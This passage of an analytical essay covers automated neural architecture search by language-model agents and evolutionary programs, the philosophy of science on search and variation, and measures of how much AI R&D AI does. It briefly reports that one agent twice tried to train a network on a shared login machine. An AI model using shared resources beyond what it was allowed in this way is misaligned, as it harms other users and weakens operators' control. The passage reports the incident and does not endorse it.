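3. It proposed one change and wrote down its reasons.
4. It edited the program or its settings and checked that the network stayed within the size limit.
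5. It logged the plan, submitted one training job and stopped until the job ended.
6. It recorded the new accuracy and the difference from the best design so far.
7. If the accuracy had risen, it kept the change. Otherwise it restored the previous version.

If $x_t$ is the current design, $x'$ the changed one and $m$ the measured accuracy, the last step is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } m(x') > m(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

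This is hill-climbing, and it gets stuck at any design that no single change improves. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by 0.2 points alone but raise it by 0.5 points together. The agent would try and undo each change separately, and never test the pair. It also could not develop several designs side by side.

The rule also does not account for noise. The agent kept four changes that each raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is one photograph if the held-out set was the usual 10,000 test photographs. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with new seeds, so some of the smaller gains are probably luck.

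### Where the gains came from

CIFAR-100 in the table is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The counts come from the published log of experiments.

| Stage | Experiments | Accepted | Best accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no access to papers | 42 | 15 (36%) | 69.67% → 95.10% |
| CIFAR-10, with access to papers | 21 | 8 (38%) | 95.10% → 96.59% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 31 | 10 (32%) | 81.34% → 83.37% |
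| ImageNet | 17 | 2 (12%) | 77.65% → 77.91% |

The first experiment added a feed-forward layer to the attention blocks, which alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21.41 points, about 80% of the total gain of 26.92. Transformers have had such a layer since 2017, and the change is logged as a new setting rather than new code, so the option was apparently already in the program people had supplied. The starting network was also small, with 1.7 million weights compared with 5.8 million at the end. The 80% figure therefore reflects a weak starting point at least as much as the quality of the agent's first idea.

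Accuracy reached 94.11% after 13 experiments, and the next 29 added only one percentage point. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to papers and code repositories. Over the following 21 experiments, accuracy rose another 1.5 points, and the share of proposals that changed code rather than only settings went from 5% to 76%. The most useful new idea added 0.60 points by placing an additional classifier partway through the network, which gives the earlier layers their own error signal.

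Access to papers may not have ended the plateau. When the agent gained that access, Safdar and Saadeldin also explicitly permitted code changes and told it to cite a published result for each proposal or declare the proposal an extrapolation. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes. The rise in the success rate, from 6 in 29 during the plateau to 8 in 21 afterwards, could also be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a rise at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

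### Rediscoveries and missed directions

The agent reached several results that were already in the literature. It found that deeper networks beat wider ones with the same number of weights, and that removing feed-forward layers hurts performance. It also found twice that a single attention head works better than several when attention operates across channels. Safdar and Saadeldin count this both as a rediscovery of earlier work on channel attention and as a departure from the usual preference for several heads.

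Some familiar parts behaved differently in this network. SwiGLU gained 0.12 points, but QK-Norm, one of the few changes that helped language models in the 2026 test, lost 0.88. Training settings did not always transfer either. Mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100. Although instructed to retune for the larger network, the agent carried over its old settings and needed several experiments to correct them.

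The agent also ignored several ideas in its instructions, including repeated runs with different seeds, training a small network to imitate a larger one, and attention restricted to the strongest channels. It usually proposed something close to its most recent success. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-undo rule and some of it to the model. Late in the project, for instance, the agent's notes included a recommendation to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but the agent next proposed another change to the same layer.

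### What people did during the run

Safdar and Saadeldin published a record of their interventions:

- At the start, they wrote the research question, the design constraints, the computing budget and the procedure for each experiment.
- During the first stage, they told the agent to stop after submitting a job and not to keep checking the queue.
- They gave it access to papers and required a citation or a declared extrapolation.
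- They chose when to move to CIFAR-100 and a larger network, and told the agent to retune the training settings.
- When progress stalled on CIFAR-100, they told it to put structural changes ahead of settings.
- They made it reread the whole log at the start of each session and introduced a summary of its findings.
- Before the ImageNet stage, they required bold structural proposals and supplied a menu of five example directions.
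- They switched the benchmark to ImageNet and ended the project after a run of failures.

They also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems while the project was active. For example, the agent twice tried to train a network on a login machine that it shared with other users.

Safdar and Saadeldin describe these interventions as strategic and say that the agent made every tactical decision. The menu makes that distinction less clear. It listed compressing the image further in additional stages, approximating attention with smaller matrices, keeping only the strongest channels, combining local and global attention, and using linear or state-space layers, which mix information with less computation. The agent later proposed adaptations of all five. Both accepted changes on ImageNet used smaller matrices, in a form borrowed from Linformer, a 2020 design. Together they gained 0.26 points,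 but with 20% more weights and only one run per design, so the gain is uncertain.

This was one run of one model on one problem, so it can't show whether other agents would also plateau, how much of the behaviour came from the procedure, or whether a human researcher with the same 2,400 GPU-hours would have done better. Safdar and Saadeldin did not run the human comparison, which they think is the experiment most likely to overturn their conclusions.

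### A thousand designs with simulated peer review

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, ran a much larger search with a system called Genesys. Genesys keeps a family tree of language-model designs, starting with ones made by humans, and stores each design as a tree of code units. A proposer agent selects one or two parent designs, reads from a library of 297 papers and suggests either replacing a unit or combining units from both parents. One example combined parts of GPT, a transformer, with parts of Mamba2, which uses a running memory instead of attention.

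A reviewer agent then scores the proposal and compares it with earlier ones. If the proposal passes, other agents write the code one unit at a time, and a program checks, among other things, that the network has no access to the words it has to predict. Building designs this way raised the share that ended in working code by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a model for the whole program directly.

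Genesys trained 1,062 designs to completion. It tested many at 14 million weights and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. Keeping several branches of the tree avoids the main weakness of hill-climbing, but testing at small sizes first still eliminates any design whose advantage appears only in larger networks.

Cheng and colleagues report that their best designs beat comparable transformers and Mamba2 on six of nine common tests. This is a modest result. A network no better than the one it is compared with would score higher on at least six of nine independent tests about a quarter of the time, and choosing the best of a thousand designs makes such a result more likely.

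### The "AlphaGo moment"

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) made far stronger claims in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, whose title refers to the Go program that surprised expert players with its 37th move in a 2016 game. They described their system, ASI-Arch, as the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". They reported that 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 GPU-hours, produced 106 record-setting designs and the first scaling law for scientific discovery.

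The designs were forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every position with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead, and its cost grows in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design of this kind. In each round, a language model modified one of the ten best designs so far, using four others as examples along with notes drawn from nearly 100 papers. The score was

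$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{loss}) + \sigma(\Delta_{benchmark}) + J\right]$$

where the two Δ terms are improvements over DeltaNet, σ is the sigmoid and *J* is another language model's rating of the design, which takes novelty and complexity into account. Liu, Nan and colleagues added the rating because a system that sees only test scores may learn to raise them without producing better designs. But it also means that a third of the score is an opinion, and a design can gain by looking original.

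Of the 1,773 small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and test scores. About 400 designs were then tested at 340 million weights, and 106 of those were labeled "state-of-the-art". Only five were trained for longer, on 15 billion tokens. They averaged between 48.18% and 48.51% on common-sense tests, while Mamba2, the best human-designed model in the comparison, scored 47.84%.

Commenters online suspected that the winners led by chance. Their leads of 0.3 to 0.7 points are small, and the published table doesn't report the spread between seeds. Allen-Zhu warns that noise often dominates even much larger comparisons. However, all five designs also had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than every human design in the comparison (26.4 to 26.8, against 27.1 for Mamba2), so a small real improvement is plausible.

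A more basic problem with the scaling law is that random sampling would also produce it. Its plot shows the number of successful designs rising in a straight line with computing time. If every trial has the same probability *p* of beating a fixed baseline, the expected number of successes after *n* trials is $pn$, which is also a straight line. The plot therefore doesn't show that discoveries became better or that the system learned from its experiments.

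The search rules also weaken the comparison with Move 37. ASI-Arch automatically discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network could see the words it was supposed to predict. This check is sensible, but it would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size.

Later descriptions are more restrained. A revised version is titled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, and *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which appears to describe the same search, says that 105 designs "surpassed the DeltaNet baseline". A newer project, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), evaluated only 63 candidates. Its chosen design adds a second, simpler memory to a recent descendant of DeltaNet. The simpler memory corrects its prediction first, and the main memory then learns from the remaining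 error. The paper reports that this design still outperformed human-designed rivals at about 1.3 billion weights, a more demanding test than ASI-Arch's winning designs faced.

### A language model writes the search space

The systems so far used a language model to propose designs one after another. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had it write a search space for a conventional algorithm. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three steps:

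1. A language model proposes networks and training settings for a task, sees their scores and tries again, for up to 160 trials. The best network becomes the starting point.
2. The model divides this network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. The result can have around $8^{20}$, or $10^{18}$, combinations.
3. The evolutionary method behind AmoebaNet searches the combinations for up to 160 more trials.

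AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, whose data included photographs, heart recordings and chess positions. The language model's starting network had already beaten them on 10. Jeong and colleagues repeated the process ten times on six tasks, and the evolutionary step gave a statistically significant improvement on three. Only the improvement on the chess task remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

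Random search did about as well as evolution in these spaces, as in several of the image-network studies. The space made a much larger difference. In classifying images made from four tiled photographs, random search had an error of 11.3% after 160 trials in the space the model built, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 trials in einspace, a general-purpose space that people had designed. But weaker language models sometimes wrote defective modules or failed to build a usable space.

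In the fluid-flow task, three language models all started from the Fourier neural operator, an existing human design. Evolution improved only one of the three networks. That network's search space included a version of the operator's central layer that needed less compute, whereas another model's alternatives all kept the original layer's main operation.

The table shows who did each of the four parts of the search.

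| System | Setting the space | Proposing | Running trials | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | People set the constraints, and the agent could rewrite code within them | Agent, with a menu from people in the last stage | Agent | Accuracy rule, while people ended each stage |
| Genesys | People fixed the form of a block and supplied papers and first designs | Agents | Agents and programs | Reviewer agent, then test scores |
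| ASI-Arch | People chose linear attention, the baseline and the papers | Language model | Language model and programs | Scores and a model's rating, while people chose the finalists |
| AgentNAS | Language model, within limits set by people | Language model, then evolution | Programs, using code from the model | Validation score |

### How much the agents inherit

All four systems built on the community's past trials. Genesys and ASI-Arch received collections of papers. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent cited at least 24 papers after it gained access to the literature, and Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that it mainly selected and adapted published ideas. Withholding papers doesn't remove their influence, because a language model's training text already includes many of them. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, for example, added the feed-forward layer before it could look anything up.

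AgentNAS partly tests whether a language model depends on recalling recipes for known problems. In seven of its tasks, Jeong and colleagues hid the subject and told the model only the shape of the data and the scoring method. The model could inspect the data but identified the subject only for chess. AgentNAS still beat the published results on three of the seven tasks, so it didn't depend entirely on such recall. It could still use general knowledge of convolutions, attention and gates, which also comes from earlier research.

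The model's first proposals drew only on what it had learned in training. On the tiled-photograph task, the first network had an error of 69.6%. Tuning only its training settings for 160 trials reduced this to 57.2%, and changing the architecture as well reduced it to 11.2%. Architecture trials brought the larger improvement on five of the six tasks that Jeong and colleagues examined this way. On the sixth, which involved language, the first network beat the one the search selected. What the model had learned in training was therefore rarely enough by itself, but these figures don't isolate the value of experimenting, because the later proposals also drew on that knowledge.

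A cleaner experiment would train two language models on the same amount of text, but for one of them, all papers and code on network architecture would be replaced with unrelated technical material. Both would run the same search several times without access to papers. If the full model needs $N_1$ trials to reach a target accuracy and the filtered one needs $N_2$, the ratio $N_2/N_1$ estimates the factor by which inherited knowledge reduces the number of trials. To measure the effect of papers supplied during the search, researchers could give them to half of the runs and keep the permissions and instructions identical, which Safdar and Saadeldin did not do. The filtering would be expensive and imperfect because programming manuals and ordinary code also contain standard network designs, and removing them could make the model worse at programming as well as less knowledgeable about architecture.

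## Is the contrast between human and automated design a false one?

Language-model agents read papers, write code and give reasons for their proposals, which makes the strong claim, that human and automated design do not differ in kind, more plausible than it was for random mutation. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. People and search programs both design networks by proposing variants, testing them and keeping some.
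2. What a search finds depends mainly on the landscape, meaning the set of possible designs and how good each one is, and much less on who or what is searching.
3. Programs can do every part of a search: setting the space, proposing candidates, running trials and selecting.
4. The theories, goals and explanations that people bring to the work make their search faster but do not turn it into something other than a search.

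If all four are true, the contrast between the two kinds of design is at most a difference of speed or quality.

### Science as variation and selection

Philosophers and psychologists were debating the first premise, for science as a whole, decades before automated architecture search. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed and then keep the ones that do. Karl Popper and Stephen Toulmin also compared the growth of knowledge to evolution. In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher of biology David Hull used the concept of fitness to explain how scientists compete and cooperate, but he didn't accept that their ideas vary blindly. His version is therefore closest to the picture of architecture research as publication and adoption, which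 describes what the community keeps but doesn't specify how its members get their ideas.

In *Against Evolutionary Epistemology*, Thagard (1980) called the similarities between biological and scientific development superficial. Scientists construct theories to explain something that puzzles them, whereas mutations arise whether or not the organism needs them. If he is right, the two processes share selection but differ in how variants arise.

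The word "blind" caused much of the disagreement. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings:

- **Random** variation makes every variant equally likely. Biology doesn't require this, since some parts of a genome mutate more often than others.
- **Undirected** variation means that a variant's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to arise. This is what biologists mean by blind.
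- **Unjustified** variation means that nobody knows in advance whether the idea is any good. Campbell retreated to this meaning in 1974.

The biologists' meaning has an exact form. Let *u* be the probability that version *A* changes into version *a*, *v* the probability of the opposite change, and *w* the fitness of each version. Variation is directed if

$$u > v \quad \text{because} \quad w(a) > w(A)$$

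Whether variation is directed depends on why researchers make some changes more often than others. Suppose they add shortcuts to networks more often than they remove them. The variation is directed if they do so because shortcuts improve networks, but not if they do so only because their software makes adding shortcuts easier than removing them.

By this definition, scientists' proposals are usually directed. Kronfeldner's main example is August Kekulé's idea that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry made that idea more likely to occur to him, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. Similarly, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's reasoning about gradients helped them both come up with the LSTM's additive memory and judge it.

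Thagard's objection correctly distinguishes guided from unguided search, but automated searches can be either, so the distinction doesn't separate people from programs. AmoebaNet's program replaced operations at random, so its mutations were unguided. Zoph and Le's controller made a choice more probable because cells containing it had scored well, so its proposals were guided. A language model trained on the literature is guided even more strongly.

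The difference is also one of degree. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes each idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness and how much its creator already knew about that usefulness. Randomly mutating a cell uses no such prior knowledge. Shazeer had some when he listed his gated layers, since gates had worked elsewhere, but he couldn't tell which would work best. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had the most, because they had shown algebraically in advance that the memory would preserve the error signal.

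### Scientists on a landscape

A simulation makes it easier to study whether the landscape matters more than the searcher, because one can change either and hold the other fixed. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents the best-known model of this kind, which places simulated scientists on a grid of 101 by 101 patches whose edges wrap around. The grid represents one research topic. Each patch is an approach to that topic, and its height is the significance of what the approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. In architecture research, a patch would be a design and its height the design's true quality.

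The scientists start at random on the flat ground and follow one of three rules:

- **Controls** ignore everyone else. They walk in a line and continue while the ground rises. If it falls, they step back and choose a new direction. If it is level, they change direction with a probability of 2%.
- **Followers** look at the eight patches around them. If somebody has already visited one that is higher than their own, they move there. If the visited ones are no higher, they try an unvisited one, or stop if none is left. If nobody has visited any of the eight, they pick one at random.
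- **Mavericks** check whether their patch is at least as high as the last one. If so, they move to a neighbouring patch that nobody has visited. If everyone has been everywhere nearby, they move to a higher patch or stop. If the ground has fallen, they step back and turn.

Mavericks did far better than the others. Four hundred mavericks explored 90% of the hills within 200 steps, while 400 followers explored 17% in 1,000. Adding ten mavericks raised the share explored by the whole group from 7% to 15% when there were 100 followers, and from 17% to 28% when there were 400. Because the increase was larger with more followers, Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks free followers who are stuck. They suggested that a good community has many followers and a few mavericks, assuming that being a maverick takes more resources.

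Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the program behind these results and found errors in two of the three rules. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers could move to a visited patch of equal height, although the published rule required a higher one, so a lone follower kept moving back and forth between the same two patches. The table shows populations of ten before and after the corrections. The average times cover only the populations that found both peaks.

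| Rule | Found both peaks, published | Average steps, published | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks had been competing against handicapped followers, much as researchers often compare new architectures with untuned baselines. The mavericks' success rate is also lower in the second study, although the critique reports no error in the maverick rule. The benefit of mixing the two groups disappeared too. When Alexander and colleagues counted each group's discoveries separately, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% alongside 50 mavericks, so the mavericks had added only what they found themselves.

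These corrected results count against the second premise. With 100 scientists and 200 steps on the same landscape, controls explored 67% of the hills, mavericks 37% and followers 23%, so changing the rule for choosing the next step made a nearly threefold difference in how much was explored.

The effect of copying also depends on the landscape. Alexander and colleagues tested a more rugged one, in which a scientist's position is a list of *N* yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on *K* others. At each step the scientist reverses one choice at random and keeps the change only if the total improves, the same keep-or-undo rule that Safdar and Saadeldin gave their agent. In a second version, everyone copies any change that helped somebody. When the values of neighbouring positions were unrelated, copying made almost no difference, with an average score of 0.70 with copying and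 0.68 without for 96 choices and *K* = 8. When neighbouring positions had related values, copying shortened the search from an average of 995 steps to 253.

Copying fails on a rugged landscape, where a change that helps one scientist's design can harm another's because their other design choices differ. QK-Norm, for example, helped language models but hurt the channel-attention network. No one knows how rugged the real landscape of architectures is, or therefore how much the community gains by copying.

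In the model, trials use no resources and a visit always reveals a patch's true height, neither of which is true of architecture research. Alexander and colleagues point out that if measurements contain errors, mavericks could miss a peak for a long time because an earlier visitor had misjudged it. This could have happened with the LSTM. After Zoph and Le's searched cell appeared to beat it, a community of pure mavericks would have left it alone, and nobody would have discovered that it did as well once tuned. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also attributes Weisberg and Muldoon's results to implausible modelling choices, but her own landscape model does find a benefit from combining explorers with followers, subject to one restriction. The argument for a mixed community is therefore still open, although the original simulation doesn't support it.

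### Spiro's evidence that the landscape sets the pattern

Spiro's study of 935 ablations is the most direct attempt to support the second premise with data from real networks. Many removals do modest damage and a few are ruinous, which gives the effect sizes a skewed distribution with a long tail. Spiro finds similar distributions for the effects of mutations in fruit flies and yeast. Since biological mutation is blind and engineers choose their changes, he infers that the pattern comes from the landscape rather than the method of search. If so, only the share of beneficial removals, which at 13% is higher than in biology, would reflect the engineers' foresight.

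Ablations can't show that the contrast is false, because they test the parts of a finished design and contain no information about how it was found. Gene knockouts have the same limitation. A better test would compare ablations of networks that people designed with ablations of networks that programs found for the same task. If it makes no difference to the design whether a person or a program did the searching, the two distributions of ablation results should match.

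The biological side of the comparison is also partly artificial. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the organisms. For the others, he generated samples from published summaries, such as the proportion of harmful mutations. He rescaled each distribution to a common average and spread before comparing their shapes. He acknowledges this and bases his main conclusions on parameters that don't need the artificial samples.

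However, his claim is wrong for one of these parameters. He fits the harmful effects with a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves whose shape value is low when very many effects are tiny and a few are large. For neural networks the value is 0.65 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.72). This is above the biological range he gives, 0.2 to 0.6, though he writes that it lies within it. The three species with direct estimates have values of about 0.4 (fruit flies), 0.3 (mice) and 0.2 (humans), all well below the confidence interval.

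The share of beneficial changes is no more reliable, because every beneficial case came from the ablations that a language model extracted. Spiro explains that his 140 hand-collected ablations are all removals, while the model also extracted replacements that improved performance. But replacements can't explain the difference, which is just as wide among removals. Thirteen per cent of the 568 removals is about 74 beneficial cases. If the 568 include the 140 hand-collected ablations, none of which was beneficial, then all 74 are among the other 428, and 17% of those were beneficial. Either the model misread some papers, or the landmark papers Spiro chose by hand differ from ordinary ones. In both cases the 13% depends on how many ablations came from each source, so it can't measure the value of foresight.

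Spiro considers whether any modular machine would give the same distribution, and answers that evolution also predicts that removals should do harm most often, replacements less often and small adjustments least. But in his own figures, replacements were harmful in 72% of cases, removals in 68% and adjustments in 51%. He also lists 14 features, including attention and gates, that different groups invented three to five times each. As he concedes, though, researchers read one another's papers, so these counts are upper limits on independent invention. The mixed ancestry of SwiGLU is a clearer example of people and a program reaching the same formula, though it is only one case.

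The second premise is therefore too strong. The searches for image networks, in which people had prepared the search space, suggest the narrower premise that the searcher matters less when people have prepared the space more carefully.

### AutoML-Zero: a search that starts from nothing

The third premise is hardest to establish for setting the search space, because most automated searches assemble parts that people invented. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed as many of those parts as they could. Their program searched for complete learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, including the network, its starting weights and its training method.

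A candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and prepares the memory. Predict reads an example and produces an answer. Learn receives the correct answer and may change the memory. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations at roughly the level of high-school mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list deliberately excludes derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. All candidates start empty, and the evolutionary loop behind AmoebaNet then applies three kinds of mutation: adding or deleting an instruction, rewriting a whole function at random, or changing what one instruction reads, writes or uses as a constant.

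Good algorithms are extremely rare in such a space. The team tested this by searching for a program that could learn a straight-line relationship from examples. To make the search easier, they allowed only the operations needed and fixed the length of each function. Random search found one acceptable program in ten million. Evolution was about five times as efficient, and its advantage grew on harder problems. In the spaces built from hand-designed layers, by contrast, random choice was hard to beat.

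In a later experiment the program wrote working code for backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight contributed to an error. The team had made this easier by again restricting the operations to those a two-layer network needs, and by generating the data with a two-layer network. They acknowledge that these choices favour known algorithms.

The main experiment dropped those restrictions. The task was to tell two categories of small photographs apart, with each image compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. The search ran as 10,000 parallel copies. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network when both were tested on pairs of categories that the search had not used. The researchers then tuned the best algorithm on full-size images and gave two hand-designed baselines the same total amount of computing, including what the search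 had used, which made the comparison fairer than most in architecture research.

| Data | Evolved algorithm | Two-layer network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The winning algorithm adds noise to its input, multiplies inputs by one another, scales every correction to the same length and sums its weights over the course of training. Researchers had already invented versions of all four techniques. The search also adapted to the length of training. When training was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

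People still did a good deal:

| Part of the work | What people decided | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the space | The 65 operations, the three functions, one example at a time, no loops | Chose the length and content of each function |
| Proposing candidates | The three kinds of mutation | Made every proposal |
| Running trials | The order of training and testing, the small tasks | Ran them all |
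| Selecting | The tasks and the score, which was the median accuracy across tasks | Chose parents and winners by score |
| Using the result | Which constants to tune, and what the code meant | Removed some redundant instructions |

The restricted search space excluded batch normalisation, which rescales values using a whole group of examples, because each candidate processed one example at a time. It also excluded convolution, and the search would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

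The cost of beginning without human designs is enormous. The program could evaluate at least 2,000 candidates a second on each processor core, and a search lasted five days. If all 10,000 processes kept up that speed, one experiment covered

$$10{,}000 \times 432{,}000 \text{ seconds} \times 2{,}000 \approx 9 \times 10^{12}$$

candidates. That is more than ten million times the middle estimate of 600,000 trials a year for the whole field, although each trial here lasted a fraction of a millisecond and the program reused scores for code it recognised as equivalent. The outcome was an algorithm slightly better than a two-layer network, on tasks for which convolutional networks had long been the usual choice.

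AutoML-Zero therefore shows that a program can set much of a search space itself if people supply a broader one around it. AgentNAS went further in one respect, because its language model wrote the modules itself, but that model had learned from human designs. Programs have now done each part of a search in one project or another, but no project has combined all the parts without relying on limits that people set or knowledge that people produced.

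### Theory that narrows the options before any trial

The first objection to the fourth premise is that researchers can derive designs from theory. Without running any trials, anyone who knows calculus can write down the four instructions that learn a straight-line relationship, while random search needs about ten million trials to find them. The LSTM's additive memory also came from an equation, so it seems wrong to call that step a search.

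A defender of the strong claim can answer that calculus itself came from earlier inquiry, full of false starts, and that theory stores the results of past searches. This is true of much engineering knowledge, such as the habit of adding shortcuts to deep networks, but it is less convincing for a derivation. Once we require the error signal to keep its size, the algebra rules out nearly every unit without anyone testing it, and it would do so however people had discovered the algebra.

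A better reply is that programs can do algebra too, so derivation is not in principle reserved for people. In practice, though, the automated searches covered so far relied on trials. Language-model agents do write down reasons for their changes, but a stated reason may have little to do with why the model proposed the change. The same doubt applies to people, since Gencoglu and colleagues accuse researchers of inventing their hypotheses after seeing the results. One could test both people and models by asking them to predict the gain before each trial. If their reasoning helps select the changes, the predictions should match the measured gains better than chance.

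### Changing the goal and the space

People also change what they are looking for. Gabora (2013) uses Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to make this point against Campbell's theory. Each sketch changed the standards he used to judge the next, so he never compared the sketches as rivals on one scale. Evolutionary programs need such a scale. AutoML-Zero gave every candidate the same kind of score, and the hills in Weisberg and Muldoon's model stay the same height however many scientists visit them.

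Architecture research has had similar shifts. In their search for the Evolved Transformer, So and Le scored candidates on translation. In their later search for Primer, with colleagues, they scored candidates on language modelling and searched a space of simpler operations. Neither program could have made that change to its own instructions. Jordan likewise changed the rules of the NanoGPT contest partway through.

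This objection weakens the middle claim more than the strong one. If the community replaces its benchmarks every few years, its history is a series of searches with different objectives, and treating it as a single search will mislead. The analysis works best for periods when most researchers accept the same benchmark, as they did with ImageNet in the 2010s.

The ability to change the goal is less useful for distinguishing people from programs. An engineer told to reduce the error on a fixed benchmark has no say in the goal, yet nobody would call her work automated. A program could also propose a new benchmark. Whether that benchmark is an improvement depends on what people want networks for. This gives people authority over the goal, but it does not make their method of design different.

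### Explanations that carry over

A search for one task returns a design for that task, whereas an explanation can also help with problems that nobody had in mind when they found it. For example, the explanation of why error signals vanish applies to any long chain of multiplications, whether the steps are words in a sentence or layers in an image network. Designers can likewise reuse RegNet's rules about width and depth.

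The search in AutoML-Zero returned only code, so Real, Liang and colleagues had to interpret it themselves. Sometimes the evolved program computed a quantity that happened to equal a good learning rate on the search tasks but would have been wrong on others. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with constants they could tune. To learn which parts mattered, they looked for fragments that appeared in independent runs, removed them from the winning programs and inserted them into simpler algorithms. They describe some of this work as time-consuming and think future programs could take it over.

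Human designs often lack an explanation of why they work too, as with SwiGLU, so an explanation can't be what makes a design human. But when people do have one, it can replace a whole series of searches, and mutation programs have nothing equivalent. Language models write explanations fluently, but it is unsettled whether those explanations can replace searches. Researchers would need to test whether an explanation from one search reduces the number of trials in a different one.

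### Whether everything is a search

The last objection is that the strong claim may be true only because "search" is defined so loosely. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* makes this criticism of Campbell. It accepts blind variation as an abstract principle that can always describe evolution at some level, but objects to using it to explain in detail how ideas or cultures change. Kronfeldner similarly argues, against one of the main defences of the theory, that if "blind" means only that we can't be sure beforehand, nearly every new hypothesis qualifies and the comparison with biology becomes trivial.

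The first premise also becomes too broad to test if a search is any process of trying something without knowing that it will work. By that definition, people and programs both search when they design networks, but so do cooks adjusting a recipe and doctors looking for a treatment. The middle claim avoids this problem because it leads to predictions that could turn out to be false.

The strong claim needs its own prediction. One candidate is that people and a program, given the same starting design, background knowledge, number of trials and scoring method, will produce changes that a judge can't tell apart, with gains of similar size. Nobody has run that experiment. METR's comparison of four agent-assisted NanoGPT records with human ones comes closest, but people had also worked on all four agent-assisted records.

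### Which version survives

The weak claim, that human designs took much trial and error, holds with some exceptions, such as the core of the LSTM. The middle claim, that it is useful to analyse the community as a search procedure, holds for periods with a stable benchmark.

The strong claim fails in its general form. Its first premise is true but uninformative, and its second is false as stated. The third holds for each part of a search taken separately, but no complete project is free of human limits or knowledge. The fourth is reasonable for goals and undecided for theory and explanation, where people have the better record so far.

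The contrast is arguably false when the task is to improve an existing design and everyone accepts the score. The important difference is then how much the searcher knows before each trial, and people and programs now overlap on that scale. Random mutation is at one end and the derivation of the LSTM's memory is at the other, with Shazeer's list of gated layers and the proposals of language-model agents somewhere between. The labels "human-designed" and "automatically designed" are therefore misleading for whole networks, most of which combine both kinds of design, but they remain accurate for particular steps, such as choosing the operations or deciding what counts as better.

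## What this means for measuring the automation of AI research

Most finished networks combine human and automated steps, so any single figure for the share of AI research done by AI adds together very different kinds of work. In 2026, AI companies began publishing such figures about their own work, and outside researchers began checking them. Splitting research into the four parts of a search makes it easier to see what each figure covers.

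### What the companies measure

In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research and development (R&D) AI does at the company, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing. The widely reported figure for AI's share of the work comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the levels. At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human in the loop. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.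 More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The ratings come from Slack messages and other work records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, the researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. The researchers compared these with tasks from January and found no increase in entirely new kinds of human work. This check matters because people may move to new tasks as AI takes over the old ones, and an index based on the old tasks would then overstate the automated share.

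Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI judge AI's work. That risk is considerable because about 64% of the work is rated level 3, just below the boundary with level 4. If the rating agent wrongly rated one in ten level-3 tasks as level 4, the index would rise by 6 or 7 points. A constant error of that size couldn't explain the whole increase since February.

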